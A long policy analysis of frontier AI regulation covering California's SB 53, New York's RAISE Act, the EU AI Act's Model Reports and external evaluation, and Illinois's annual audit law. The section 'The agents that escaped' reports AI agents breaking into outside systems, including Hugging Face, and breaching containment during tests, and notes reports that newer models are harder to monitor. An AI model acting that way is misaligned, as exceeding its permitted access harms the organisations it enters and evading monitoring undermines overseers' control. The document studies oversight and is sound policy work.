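The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from a team based at Stanford University, gives a rough picture of disclosure just before SB 53 took effect. A company earns one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses about how it builds its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged about 41 points, compared with 58 for the companies in the 2024 edition.

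| Company | Score out of 100, December 2025 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Anthropic | 46 |
| Google | 41 |
| OpenAI | 35 |
| Meta | 31 |
| xAI | 14 |

The researchers had revised the questions and the list of companies, so the fall in the average does not prove that individual companies became more secretive by that amount. Comparing companies in the same year is more informative. IBM's score shows that a company can answer nearly all the questions and stay in business, although IBM faces less pressure than OpenAI or Google to hide how it trains the most capable models.

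SB 53 would raise these scores only a little, and a company could comply fully with it and still get a low score. Much of the index concerns training data, computing power and the effects of a model after its release, which the transparency report does not have to cover. A separate California law, in force since the same day, requires some disclosure about training data. A company with a dangerous model could also get a high score, because the researchers award points for disclosing information, whatever it reveals.

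### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature first passed would have prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the text close to California's. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a transparency report by the time they release a model.

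New York's amended act is stricter than SB 53 in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days. The shorter deadline would matter during an attack that was still spreading, but only if the event met the law's definition of an incident. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a new state office will oversee the companies. But the act shares the main weakness of California's law, which is that developers can publish the report on release day without anyone's approval.

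When several states have similar laws, a company can more easily write one report for all of them, and OpenAI now presents state laws as a possible basis for a national standard. Congress could also override the state laws, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order intended to discourage state regulation of AI, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

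### Can companies be trusted to set their own rules?

The main objection to SB 53 is that developers choose their own standards and then judge whether they have met them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, raised this while accusing OpenAI of failing to do even what the law requires. He told Nolan that the law basically asked companies to adopt a voluntary safety plan of their choice and "communicate honestly about it".

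Supporters reply that the law turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Before 2026, a company that ignored its safety framework risked only bad publicity. Supporters also argue that the approach lets the rules change as quickly as the technology. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write that legislators may lock in bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws while relying on the companies' technical expertise.

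The reply is correct about the change in legal status, but that change also affects what companies will promise. Suppose one developer's framework says that an outside laboratory will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and that the company will not release a model that fails. Another developer's framework says only that the company will carry out appropriate testing. An investigator can easily tell whether the first company kept its word, while the second could defend almost anything it did. The first company has therefore taken on more legal risk by being more careful. OpenAI has already relied on an ambiguous sentence to defend GPT-5.3-Codex.

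Companies that have published detailed frameworks must publicly justify any material change to them, and customers, employees and journalists may notice if they weaken their commitments. This pressure is weakest on companies that never promised much. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make, and they say the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better information about serious incidents. Wiener predicted in February 2026 that audits could return under California's next governor, Broadband Breakfast reported. Illinois already requires an annual independent audit.

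An audit would still measure a company against its own framework. To fix this directly, California would have to set some minimum contents for the frameworks itself, such as a named test for each catastrophic risk and a result that rules out release. It could start with a smaller change, requiring companies to publish the transparency report a fixed number of days before release instead of "before, or concurrently with" it. OpenAI would then have had to disclose how it interpreted its own framework while there was still time to challenge that interpretation.

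## The European Union's risk report to a regulator before release

California makes developers publish a short report on each new frontier model. In the European Union, developers must send a much longer report to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office, and most of it stays confidential. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to test a model itself and fine its developer.

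The AI Act, a binding EU law from 2024, states in a few lines what developers of the most capable models must do. The details are in a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). It sets out ten commitments on safety and security, including one to write a "Model Report" for each model.

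### Which models the rules cover

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The law, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike California's definition of catastrophic risk, this one sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

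The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The 40 MW data centre that falls outside New York's order could perform that many in under ten days. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that amount of computing. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, on grounds such as its test results, number of users or access to tools. This matters because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power.

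Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave; to assess and reduce systemic risks; to report serious incidents; and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The Model Report and outside evaluators come from the Code, and the article does not mention them.

### What the Model Report contains

Samwald and colleagues require the report to include:

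- a description of the model, how the developer trained it, what it can do and how it is supposed to behave;
- the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, including its safety margins and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
- the results of its risk assessment and tests, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
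- the safeguards against misuse and theft, and their limits;
- any available reports from external evaluators, or a justification for not using them;
- developments that could change the level of risk, such as a new training method.

The random samples are a useful check, because a developer that chose its own examples could pick the reassuring ones. But if a model gives a dangerous answer in one run out of ten, five random samples will contain no dangerous answer about 59% of the time. The developer must provide more random samples if the AI Office asks for them.

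The second item is the most important. A signatory must decide in advance what level of risk it would accept, and must not go ahead with a model that exceeds it. As in California, the developer writes the standard, but in the EU it must defend its decision to officials who can demand the evidence behind it.

Those officials don't have to approve the report, and the developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model. The Commission can, however, restrict or withdraw a model that it considers too risky. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, as AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reported.

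### The deadline, the delay and the public summary

The developer must write the report before it places the model on the EU market, and must give the AI Office access to it by the time of release. It may redact only what national security law requires. The Code sets no waiting period, so the AI Office, like the public in California, may first see the report on release day.

A developer may send the full report up to 15 business days after release if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it immediately sends an interim report. The interim report must give the developer's reasons for proceeding and any developments that change the level of risk. For a model released on Monday 1 June 2026, the full report would have been due on 22 June, so the regulator would have had the company's argument for three weeks without most of the supporting test results.

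A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines the reasoning in its risk report must update the report before releasing the change. It must also update the report for each of its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

The public is entitled to much less than the regulator. A signatory must publish a summary of its Model Report, with a high-level account of the risk assessment and the safeguards, but only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken a safeguard. It need not publish a summary for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

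### When outsiders must test the model

In addition to its own tests, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risk. There are two exceptions.

The first is for models similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. The reference model must have completed the Code's full risk process or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and there must be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model must create no materially different danger, score at most negligibly higher on the relevant benchmarks, and have no known feature that would foreseeably raise the risk.

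Suppose a developer's flagship model solves 40% of the problems in a hacking test. A cheaper version that solves 35% could qualify for the exception, while a new flagship that solves 60% could not. This seems sensible, because outside evaluators are scarce and should spend their time on models that are more capable than earlier ones. But the comparison only works if the benchmark can still distinguish between models. If the old flagship solves 98% of the problems, a much more dangerous successor may score the same. Outside evaluators may also never have tested a reference model that predates the Code.

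A developer may also go without an outside evaluation if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. It must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and must treat the missing evaluation as additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could benefit a developer whose contract terms deter evaluators, unless the AI Office examines those terms as well as the search.

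The evaluators need expertise in the risk concerned, experience of testing models and good information security. The developer must give them adequate access, information, time and resources. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns on AI risk, lists the Code's examples of access: the model's internal activations, its raw outputs, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. That last version matters most because an evaluator who can test only the finished product may learn that it refuses to help with a weapon, but not what someone could get from it by bypassing the refusal.

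The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. It also bars developers from storing or analysing evaluators' test inputs and outputs without the evaluators' express permission, which makes it harder to prepare a model for the test.

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that external evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time. They object that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. The Code only gives examples, so a developer can argue that less was adequate for its model. The Commission has begun to address this problem. Virkkunen said it sent developers guidance on external evaluation along with its first questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.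 The Commission also said that the AI Office has asked outside experts to help it develop requirements for evaluators' independence and qualifications.

### Who signed and what refusal changes

The Code has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, gives the positions of the main developers. (She refers to xAI as X, the social network it owns.)

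| Developer | Position on the Code | How it can show that it complies with Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI | Signed | By following the safety chapter |
| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter | By following the safety chapter |
| Meta | Refused to sign | By other means, which the Commission assesses |

xAI's partial signature makes no difference to its safety duties. It has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

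Meta's refusal doesn't exempt it from the Act. *Article 55* requires a developer outside the Code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", and the developer can receive the same fines. Meta does avoid the Code's specific promises. It can propose another form of report, or other arrangements for testing, and leave the Commission to show why they are inadequate. But it gives up a method of compliance that the Commission has already accepted, and it can expect more questions.

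The point is clearest with external evaluation. Virkkunen told Portuguese journalists in November that the AI Act requires very capable models to be tested by outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). That is a fair summary for signatories of the Code, but Meta could reply that Article 55 requires an evaluation without specifying who must carry it out.

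Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, announced in July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code. He said it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Code does add a good deal to Article 55, but a voluntary code is a reasonable place for such detail. Without it, developers would have to guess what "adequate" means and find out during an investigation whether they were right.

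### Powers since August 2026

The Commission usually starts by requesting information. If the reply is insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself. The office can also appoint independent experts, and it can investigate a systemic risk after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of outside experts whom the Commission appointed in June 2026. If it finds a problem, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the EU market.

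The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with worldwide annual turnover above €500 million, 3% of that turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation under California's law.

The Commission used these powers within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* appeared on 26 August. The Commission sent safety questions to about ten developers of the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies. It asked how they prevent people or AI from stealing their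 models, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. It asked other companies about copyright.

These were "simple" requests, according to their title. Euractiv reported that a company that ignores one gets a second request, and only then risks a fine for not answering. Virkkunen said in November that all the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers, according to *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* in Diário de Notícias.

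### The agents that escaped

The first serious test of the system concerns security incidents rather than Model Reports. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. California officials decided that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state law's reporting threshold. The EU's rules are broader, and the Code gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to the law firm BCLP. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials cited in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

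That is an advantage of reporting to a regulator, but the reports were incomplete. On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions. Three days later, Virkkunen explained that the Commission lacked a full picture, had learned of some cases from the press, and suspected that companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the questions covered every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed as a result. The panel's experts helped write the questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

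In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January, citing people familiar with the matter. According to the article, the Commission's spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Four months after its powers took effect, the Commission had not announced any fine against either company or any restriction on their models.

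Any proceedings will have to deal with the Act's exclusion of research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market, because the agents escaped during testing. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, argue that this exclusion leaves Europeans unprotected. The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could enforce the law "starting from the testing phase" if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*.

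Regnier has some support in the text, because Article 55 requires developers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. Bloomberg's sources suggest a similar argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. The argument is strongest for a model that the company already sells in Europe or later releases there. The exclusion is much harder to get around for a model that stays inside the company, and the developer doesn't have to submit a Model Report for it either. The European Commission acknowledges in its *General FAQ* that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

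### What confidentiality buys and what it costs

The argument for keeping the report confidential is that some of the evidence a regulator needs is too dangerous to publish. Suppose a test shows a model breaking into widely used hospital software through a flaw that the manufacturer has not yet fixed. The AI Office needs the record of that attack to judge whether the developer's safeguards would stop it, but publishing the record would show criminals how to carry it out. In a public report, the developer could say only that the model had strong hacking abilities, which would do little to help the office judge the safeguards.

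Developers also want to protect commercial secrets. When Google signed the Code in July 2025, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow the development of AI models in Europe. The Act addresses much of this concern because it requires the Commission to keep the information it receives confidential, so developers have no excuse for giving the AI Office a vague report.

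But outsiders can no longer check the developer's reasoning. The Midas Project was able to accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rules with GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published both the rules and the safety report. If the disputed passage had appeared only in a Model Report, the disagreement would have stayed between OpenAI and the AI Office, or the AI Office might have missed the issue.

They cannot judge the regulator either. Regnier said the rules were working because they had already made companies hand over information, but he declined to give details. Outsiders can hardly tell whether the office has examined a report closely or filed it unread. Political pressure makes this more serious. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and the Commission could quietly drop a confidential inquiry.

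Civil-society groups want the Commission to verify more and to act sooner. In a November open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain complained that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results, and to follow up its questions with evaluations, fines and market bans where necessary. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which has also pressed for enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years".

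The AI Office's capacity is a fair worry. It has about 125 staff for all its work, including 38 whom the Commission added in the summer, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Benifei thinks that is far too few. Money alone won't solve the problem, because the office also depends on access to models built abroad. The New Indian Express reported that it took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos model after the United States imposed export controls. AI workers can send tips to the office through a confidential channel, and the EU Whistleblower Directive can protect them. Their tips could reveal what a Model Report leaves out.

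The AI Office could make its work easier to judge without publishing dangerous evidence. For each model, it could announce when the report arrived, whether the developer used the 15-day delay, who did the external evaluation (or which exception applied), and whether officials still had unanswered questions. Journalists and researchers could then see whether a developer had released a model while the regulator was still waiting for test results.

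## Illinois's annual independent audit of frontier developers

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the first state law to require a yearly outside audit of the companies that build frontier models. Private auditors hired by the developers will do much of the checking in Illinois, whereas the EU relies on a government office to check what developers tell it.

The audit is the main addition SB 315 makes to California's SB 53. Much of SB 315 copies the California law, including its definitions of a frontier model and of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois, California and New York as using "the same core regulatory template".

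### Who must hire an auditor, and when

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of large frontier developers. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A developer whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029 and have to hire auditors from 1 April.

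According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, most of the law's duties start on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit requirements start a year later. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, says the whole law takes effect in 2028, but the Act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state from the start of 2027. The delay to the framework matters little, because California already requires one from the same companies.

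A company must "annually retain" an auditor, but the Act sets no date by which the auditor must finish. The company has 30 days after receiving the report to publish it. If a developer hires its first auditor in late 2028, the public may not see the report until well into 2029.

### What the auditor checks

The audit covers compliance with only one section of the Act, which requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish transparency reports, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal deployment. The section also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

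The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the audit as a check on whether a company follows its own framework. That is the main task, but the ban on false statements broadens it somewhat. If a company states in its transparency report that outside experts tested a model's hacking ability, the auditor should ask for the contract and the results.

The audit does not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, because they come under other sections of the law. An auditor could therefore find a company compliant even if it had never told the state about a serious incident. The auditor might still discover the failure, because the framework must describe how the company responds to incidents.

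The auditor's report must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The lead auditor signs the report.

Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything the developer has published under the Act. The developer may require them to read documents on its premises, restrict their notes and forbid copies. Some of these limits are sensible, because an auditor's laptop would be an obvious target for anyone trying to steal the developer's secrets. But an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to compare hundreds of test records with the promises in the developer's framework.

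The Act does not mention interviews with staff or tests of the model. An auditor could reasonably argue that "materials" includes logs of tests the company has already run, but would have a harder time insisting on running new tests.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed rules under almost the same name, but nobody has agreed on equivalent rules for the safety of frontier models. Auditors must also have experience employing or contracting with technical experts in the subject. A large accounting firm could probably qualify by bringing in a few specialists.

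### What the public and the state receive

The company must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The company makes the redactions, on the same grounds as in California and with the same duty to explain them.

The state has no clear right to the full report. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that developers must provide "the audit report" to officials, but under the Act even an Attorney General who specifically requests the report receives a version "with redactions". DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) also finds no explicit right to an unredacted copy. The Act does exempt any unredacted report the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials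 to obtain one sometimes, perhaps by subpoena. Until they do, the developer decides what to redact, even if the report contains evidence that it broke its own rules.

Skipping the audit, failing to publish the report and failing to follow the framework all count as violations, and only the Attorney General can sue over them. A company faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for its first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a company skipped three annual audits and a court counted each as one violation, the maximum penalty for the missing audits would be $7 million.

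An unfavourable report does not itself trigger a penalty, but it could give the Attorney General evidence of a breach. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators" and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers secret. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, suggest that companies run a trial audit before the law requires one. A company that finds and corrects failures this way does what the legislature wanted, although it need not publish the trial's results.

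The Act provides no penalty for an auditor that writes a false report. Illinois also does not require auditors to hold a state licence, so it cannot punish them by revoking one.

### How a dangerous model could pass

Suppose a developer's framework promises that staff will spend two days testing whether each new model can help with biological weapons, then send the results to the chief executive, who will record a decision on release. Tests suggest that the latest model would give a novice substantial help. The chief executive reads the results, approves the release and records the decision, and the company summarises the tests accurately in its transparency report.

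The auditor asks for the test records, the message to the chief executive, the decision and the published summary. All four exist and are consistent, so the auditor reports that the company has complied. As long as the framework covers the ten subjects on the state's list, the Act does not allow the auditor to fail the company for having weak rules.

Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, helped shape the bill and acknowledges this limit. He told Dougherty that a company could do everything its framework promised and have an evaluator confirm it, "and yet it's still a risky thing to have out in the world". He wants outside evaluators to judge whether a model is ready for release.

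In the example, the law still required the company to publish the alarming result, at least in summary, and the company risked a penalty for a false statement if it called the model harmless. Knowing that an auditor would later read the files gave it another reason to be accurate. But people would have been using the model for months before the auditor arrived.

Vague promises can also leave an auditor with nothing to check. The NYU Stern Center quotes one from an existing framework: "we may also solicit external expert input". The company keeps that promise whether or not it consults anyone.

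Illinois requires a framework to describe how the company "approaches" each subject. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the original text of the RAISE Act, requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. Companies will probably write one framework for all three states, so auditors in Illinois could have a more specific document to work from than Illinois requires.

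### How the clause survived in Illinois

Industry's main objection was to the audit. Dougherty reports that Ninia Linero of TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, told a committee on 20 May that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. According to the NYU Stern Center, NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) and the Chamber of Progress similarly argued that the requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards.

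OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. The House passed it by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to the news site MeriTalk. All five opponents were Republicans.

The NYU Stern Center responds to the trade groups that the delay until 2028 leaves time to develop auditors and methods. It also argues that the audit is modest because it mostly tests whether a company kept its promises, not whether its models are safe.

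The second reply is better. An auditor needs little judgement to establish that a company ran a test it had promised. Assessing internal controls, or deciding whether a statement about risk was misleading, takes more judgement, but auditors in other industries make such judgements. The delay will help only if someone uses it to write standards, and the Act doesn't give anyone that job. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the emergency management agency issue non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves.

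Other state laws help explain the two developers' support. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April that the federal government was well placed to lead on safety, but that Illinois, California and New York could create a "de facto national direction of travel". Lawmakers estimated that the three states account for about 40% of the US market for AI, but only 20% of the population. A company that already had to comply with California's law would lose little by accepting a similar one. Both companies also use outside evaluators voluntarily, so they may have expected an audit to cost them less than it would cost their competitors.

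### The clause New York dropped

New York's RAISE Act once contained almost the same requirement, but two secondary accounts of what happened to it conflict with each other and with the texts of the bills. The NYU Stern Center says New York initially passed an audit requirement, then removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by industry. Dougherty says the New York law requires a single audit, when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify.

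As introduced on 27 March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The duty began on the law's effective date or 90 days after a developer "first qualifies", whichever was later. That phrase only set the starting date, though it may explain the idea that the act required a single audit.

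The version of 9 June 2025 contains no audit clause, and both houses passed it three days later, according to the legislative database Open States. Legislators had therefore dropped the audit before the bill reached Governor Hochul, whose later negotiations with them removed other parts. The 2026 text has no audit clause either, and Cooley confirms that New York does not require an audit. Industry lobbying may well have played a part, but it must have succeeded earlier than the NYU Stern Center suggests.

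The original bill was stronger than the Illinois law in three ways:

- The Attorney General could see the unredacted audit report on request.
- A developer had to write its safety rules in enough detail for a third party to "readily ascertain" whether it had followed them. This would have ruled out most of the vague promises that auditors cannot check.
- The maximum penalty was 5% of the cost of the computing power used to train the developer's frontier models, and 15% for later violations. For a developer that had spent $1 billion, the limits would have been $50 million and $150 million.

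The New York State Senate's June version replaced those percentages with fixed limits of $10 million and $30 million. The amended law lowered the limits again, to match those in Illinois.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

In Illinois, the developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie any payment to the audit's result. The auditor must also report its staff's conflicts of interest. These rules prevent the crudest arrangements, such as a bonus for a clean report.

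But the developer still chooses the auditor, negotiates the fee and decides whether to rehire the firm. An auditor that writes a harsh report in 2028 may lose the contract for 2029. The pressure to be lenient is likely to be strong because there are so few clients. The EU's AI Office sent its first safety questions to about ten developers, so losing one client could cost a specialist auditor about a tenth of its possible business, and the other developers would probably learn the reason.

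The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear, for example, whether a firm that also earns money advising the developer on safety has one. The Act also does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

One argument for letting developers hire and pay their own auditors is that a lenient auditor risks its reputation. Investors and customers may give little weight to a clean report from a firm that never finds problems, so a developer that wants to impress them has a reason to hire a strict auditor. This works only if readers can tell strict auditors from lenient ones, which redactions make harder. The arrangement is also common elsewhere. Large online platforms in the EU, for example, pay for their own independent audits under the Digital Services Act.

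### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much the choice of auditor matters comes from a two-year field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state already required the most polluting plants to submit an annual environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

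The experiment covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system and left the rest under the old one. For the plants in the new system, they made four changes:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent a separate team to repeat some of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate readings.

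Under the old system, plants chose their own auditors, who reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke. Repeat measurements showed that the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were inventing figures that would pass.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount relative to the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, presumably because they expected the regulator to act once it received accurate figures.

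The experiment gives good reason to doubt that Illinois's independence rules will be enough. It does not show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, because the researchers also changed the payment and added the checks at the same time. A reform that copied only random assignment might achieve less.

Some features of the Gujarat experiment would also be difficult to reproduce in AI. Anyone with the right instrument can remeasure the dust in a chimney. A second auditor could check whether and when a developer ran a promised test, but two competent auditors might honestly disagree about whether its internal controls were adequate. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and a pool of auditors to draw from. If only three firms can audit a frontier developer and two of them advise it, random assignment would have only one independent firm to draw from.

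The plants also had to meet a limit the state had set, so an accurate reading above it showed the regulator that the plant was breaking the law. An honest audit of an AI developer shows only whether the company followed its own framework. In the biological weapons example, a perfectly independent auditor would have reached the same favourable conclusion.

Illinois could still adopt parts of the Gujarat system fairly cheaply. The Act already makes large developers share the state's costs of administering the law, so the legislature could add the auditors' fees to those costs and let the emergency management agency choose the auditors. The state could also pay a second firm to repeat part of one audit each year. The agency would need access to the unredacted reports to compare the results.

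### How much assurance an audit gives

Two audits with clean reports can deserve very different degrees of trust. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to develop outside audits of AI companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), he and his colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that would indicate how thoroughly an auditor had checked a company's claims.

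At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time with limited access, much as outside evaluators already do. At levels 2 and 3, they get progressively more access and rely less on the company's word. At level 4, they verify the company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company is trying to deceive them. That degree of confidence could support an international agreement between countries that don't trust each other.

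In the biological weapons example, an auditor at the lowest level might read the company's account of its two-day test. A more thorough auditor would want the original logs and private interviews with the staff who ran it. At the highest level, the auditor would need a way to discover a second test whose results the company had hidden.

Illinois does not specify a level. The Act lets a company restrict auditors to reading documents on its premises, so an audit near the bottom of the scale could probably satisfy the law. Requiring companies to state the level in the published summary would add little burden and would show readers how much the auditor had checked.

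The levels describe how confident readers can be in a finding, not how safe the company is. A level 4 audit would prove beyond reasonable doubt that a company had followed its framework, even if that framework was weak. Brundage and his colleagues therefore also want auditors to judge a company's practices against outside standards, which Illinois does not ask them to do.

### California's rules for auditors

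Illinois makes developers hire an auditor but leaves the auditing profession largely unregulated. California now regulates AI auditors through two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, without making developers hire one. Governor Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

AB 1405 requires anyone in California who sells or carries out an AI audit for compliance with state law to register with the state from 1 January 2029. Auditors must describe their services and procedures, and keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. They may not review their own earlier work, or take on an audit if a financial, business or employment interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. An audit firm may not assign anyone who held a responsible position in the area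 under audit at the company in the previous 12 months.

These rules settle several points that the Illinois law leaves open. For example, a firm that had designed a developer's safety tests could not audit them. But auditors have to list the California laws under which they work, which suggests that the rules may not apply to an audit required by Illinois, even one done in San Francisco.

SB 813 adds a voluntary status for state-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations. An audit can help a developer limit its legal liability for harm caused by its AI. This gives developers a reason to volunteer, but it also makes a lenient report more valuable to them. It is therefore important that the state strictly supervises the organisations it approves.

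On 18 September Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year. If the registration deadline is one of them, California's register could open at about the time Illinois's audits begin. His order also raises the possibility of placing approved auditors inside frontier AI companies.

Virginia is at an earlier stage. DLA Piper reports that the state's recently enacted SB 384 directs officials to study the feasibility and effects of a system of independent verification organisations.

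| Measure | Must developers have an audit? | State or federal control of auditors | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | None beyond the rules in the Act | Signed July 2026 |
| California AB 1405 | No | Compulsory registration | Signed September 2026 |
| California SB 813 | No | Voluntary approval by the state | Signed September 2026 |
| Virginia SB 384 | No | Under study | Enacted |
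| Great American AI Act | Yes, for large frontier developers | Federal licence | Discussion draft |

### Federal audits and the future of state laws

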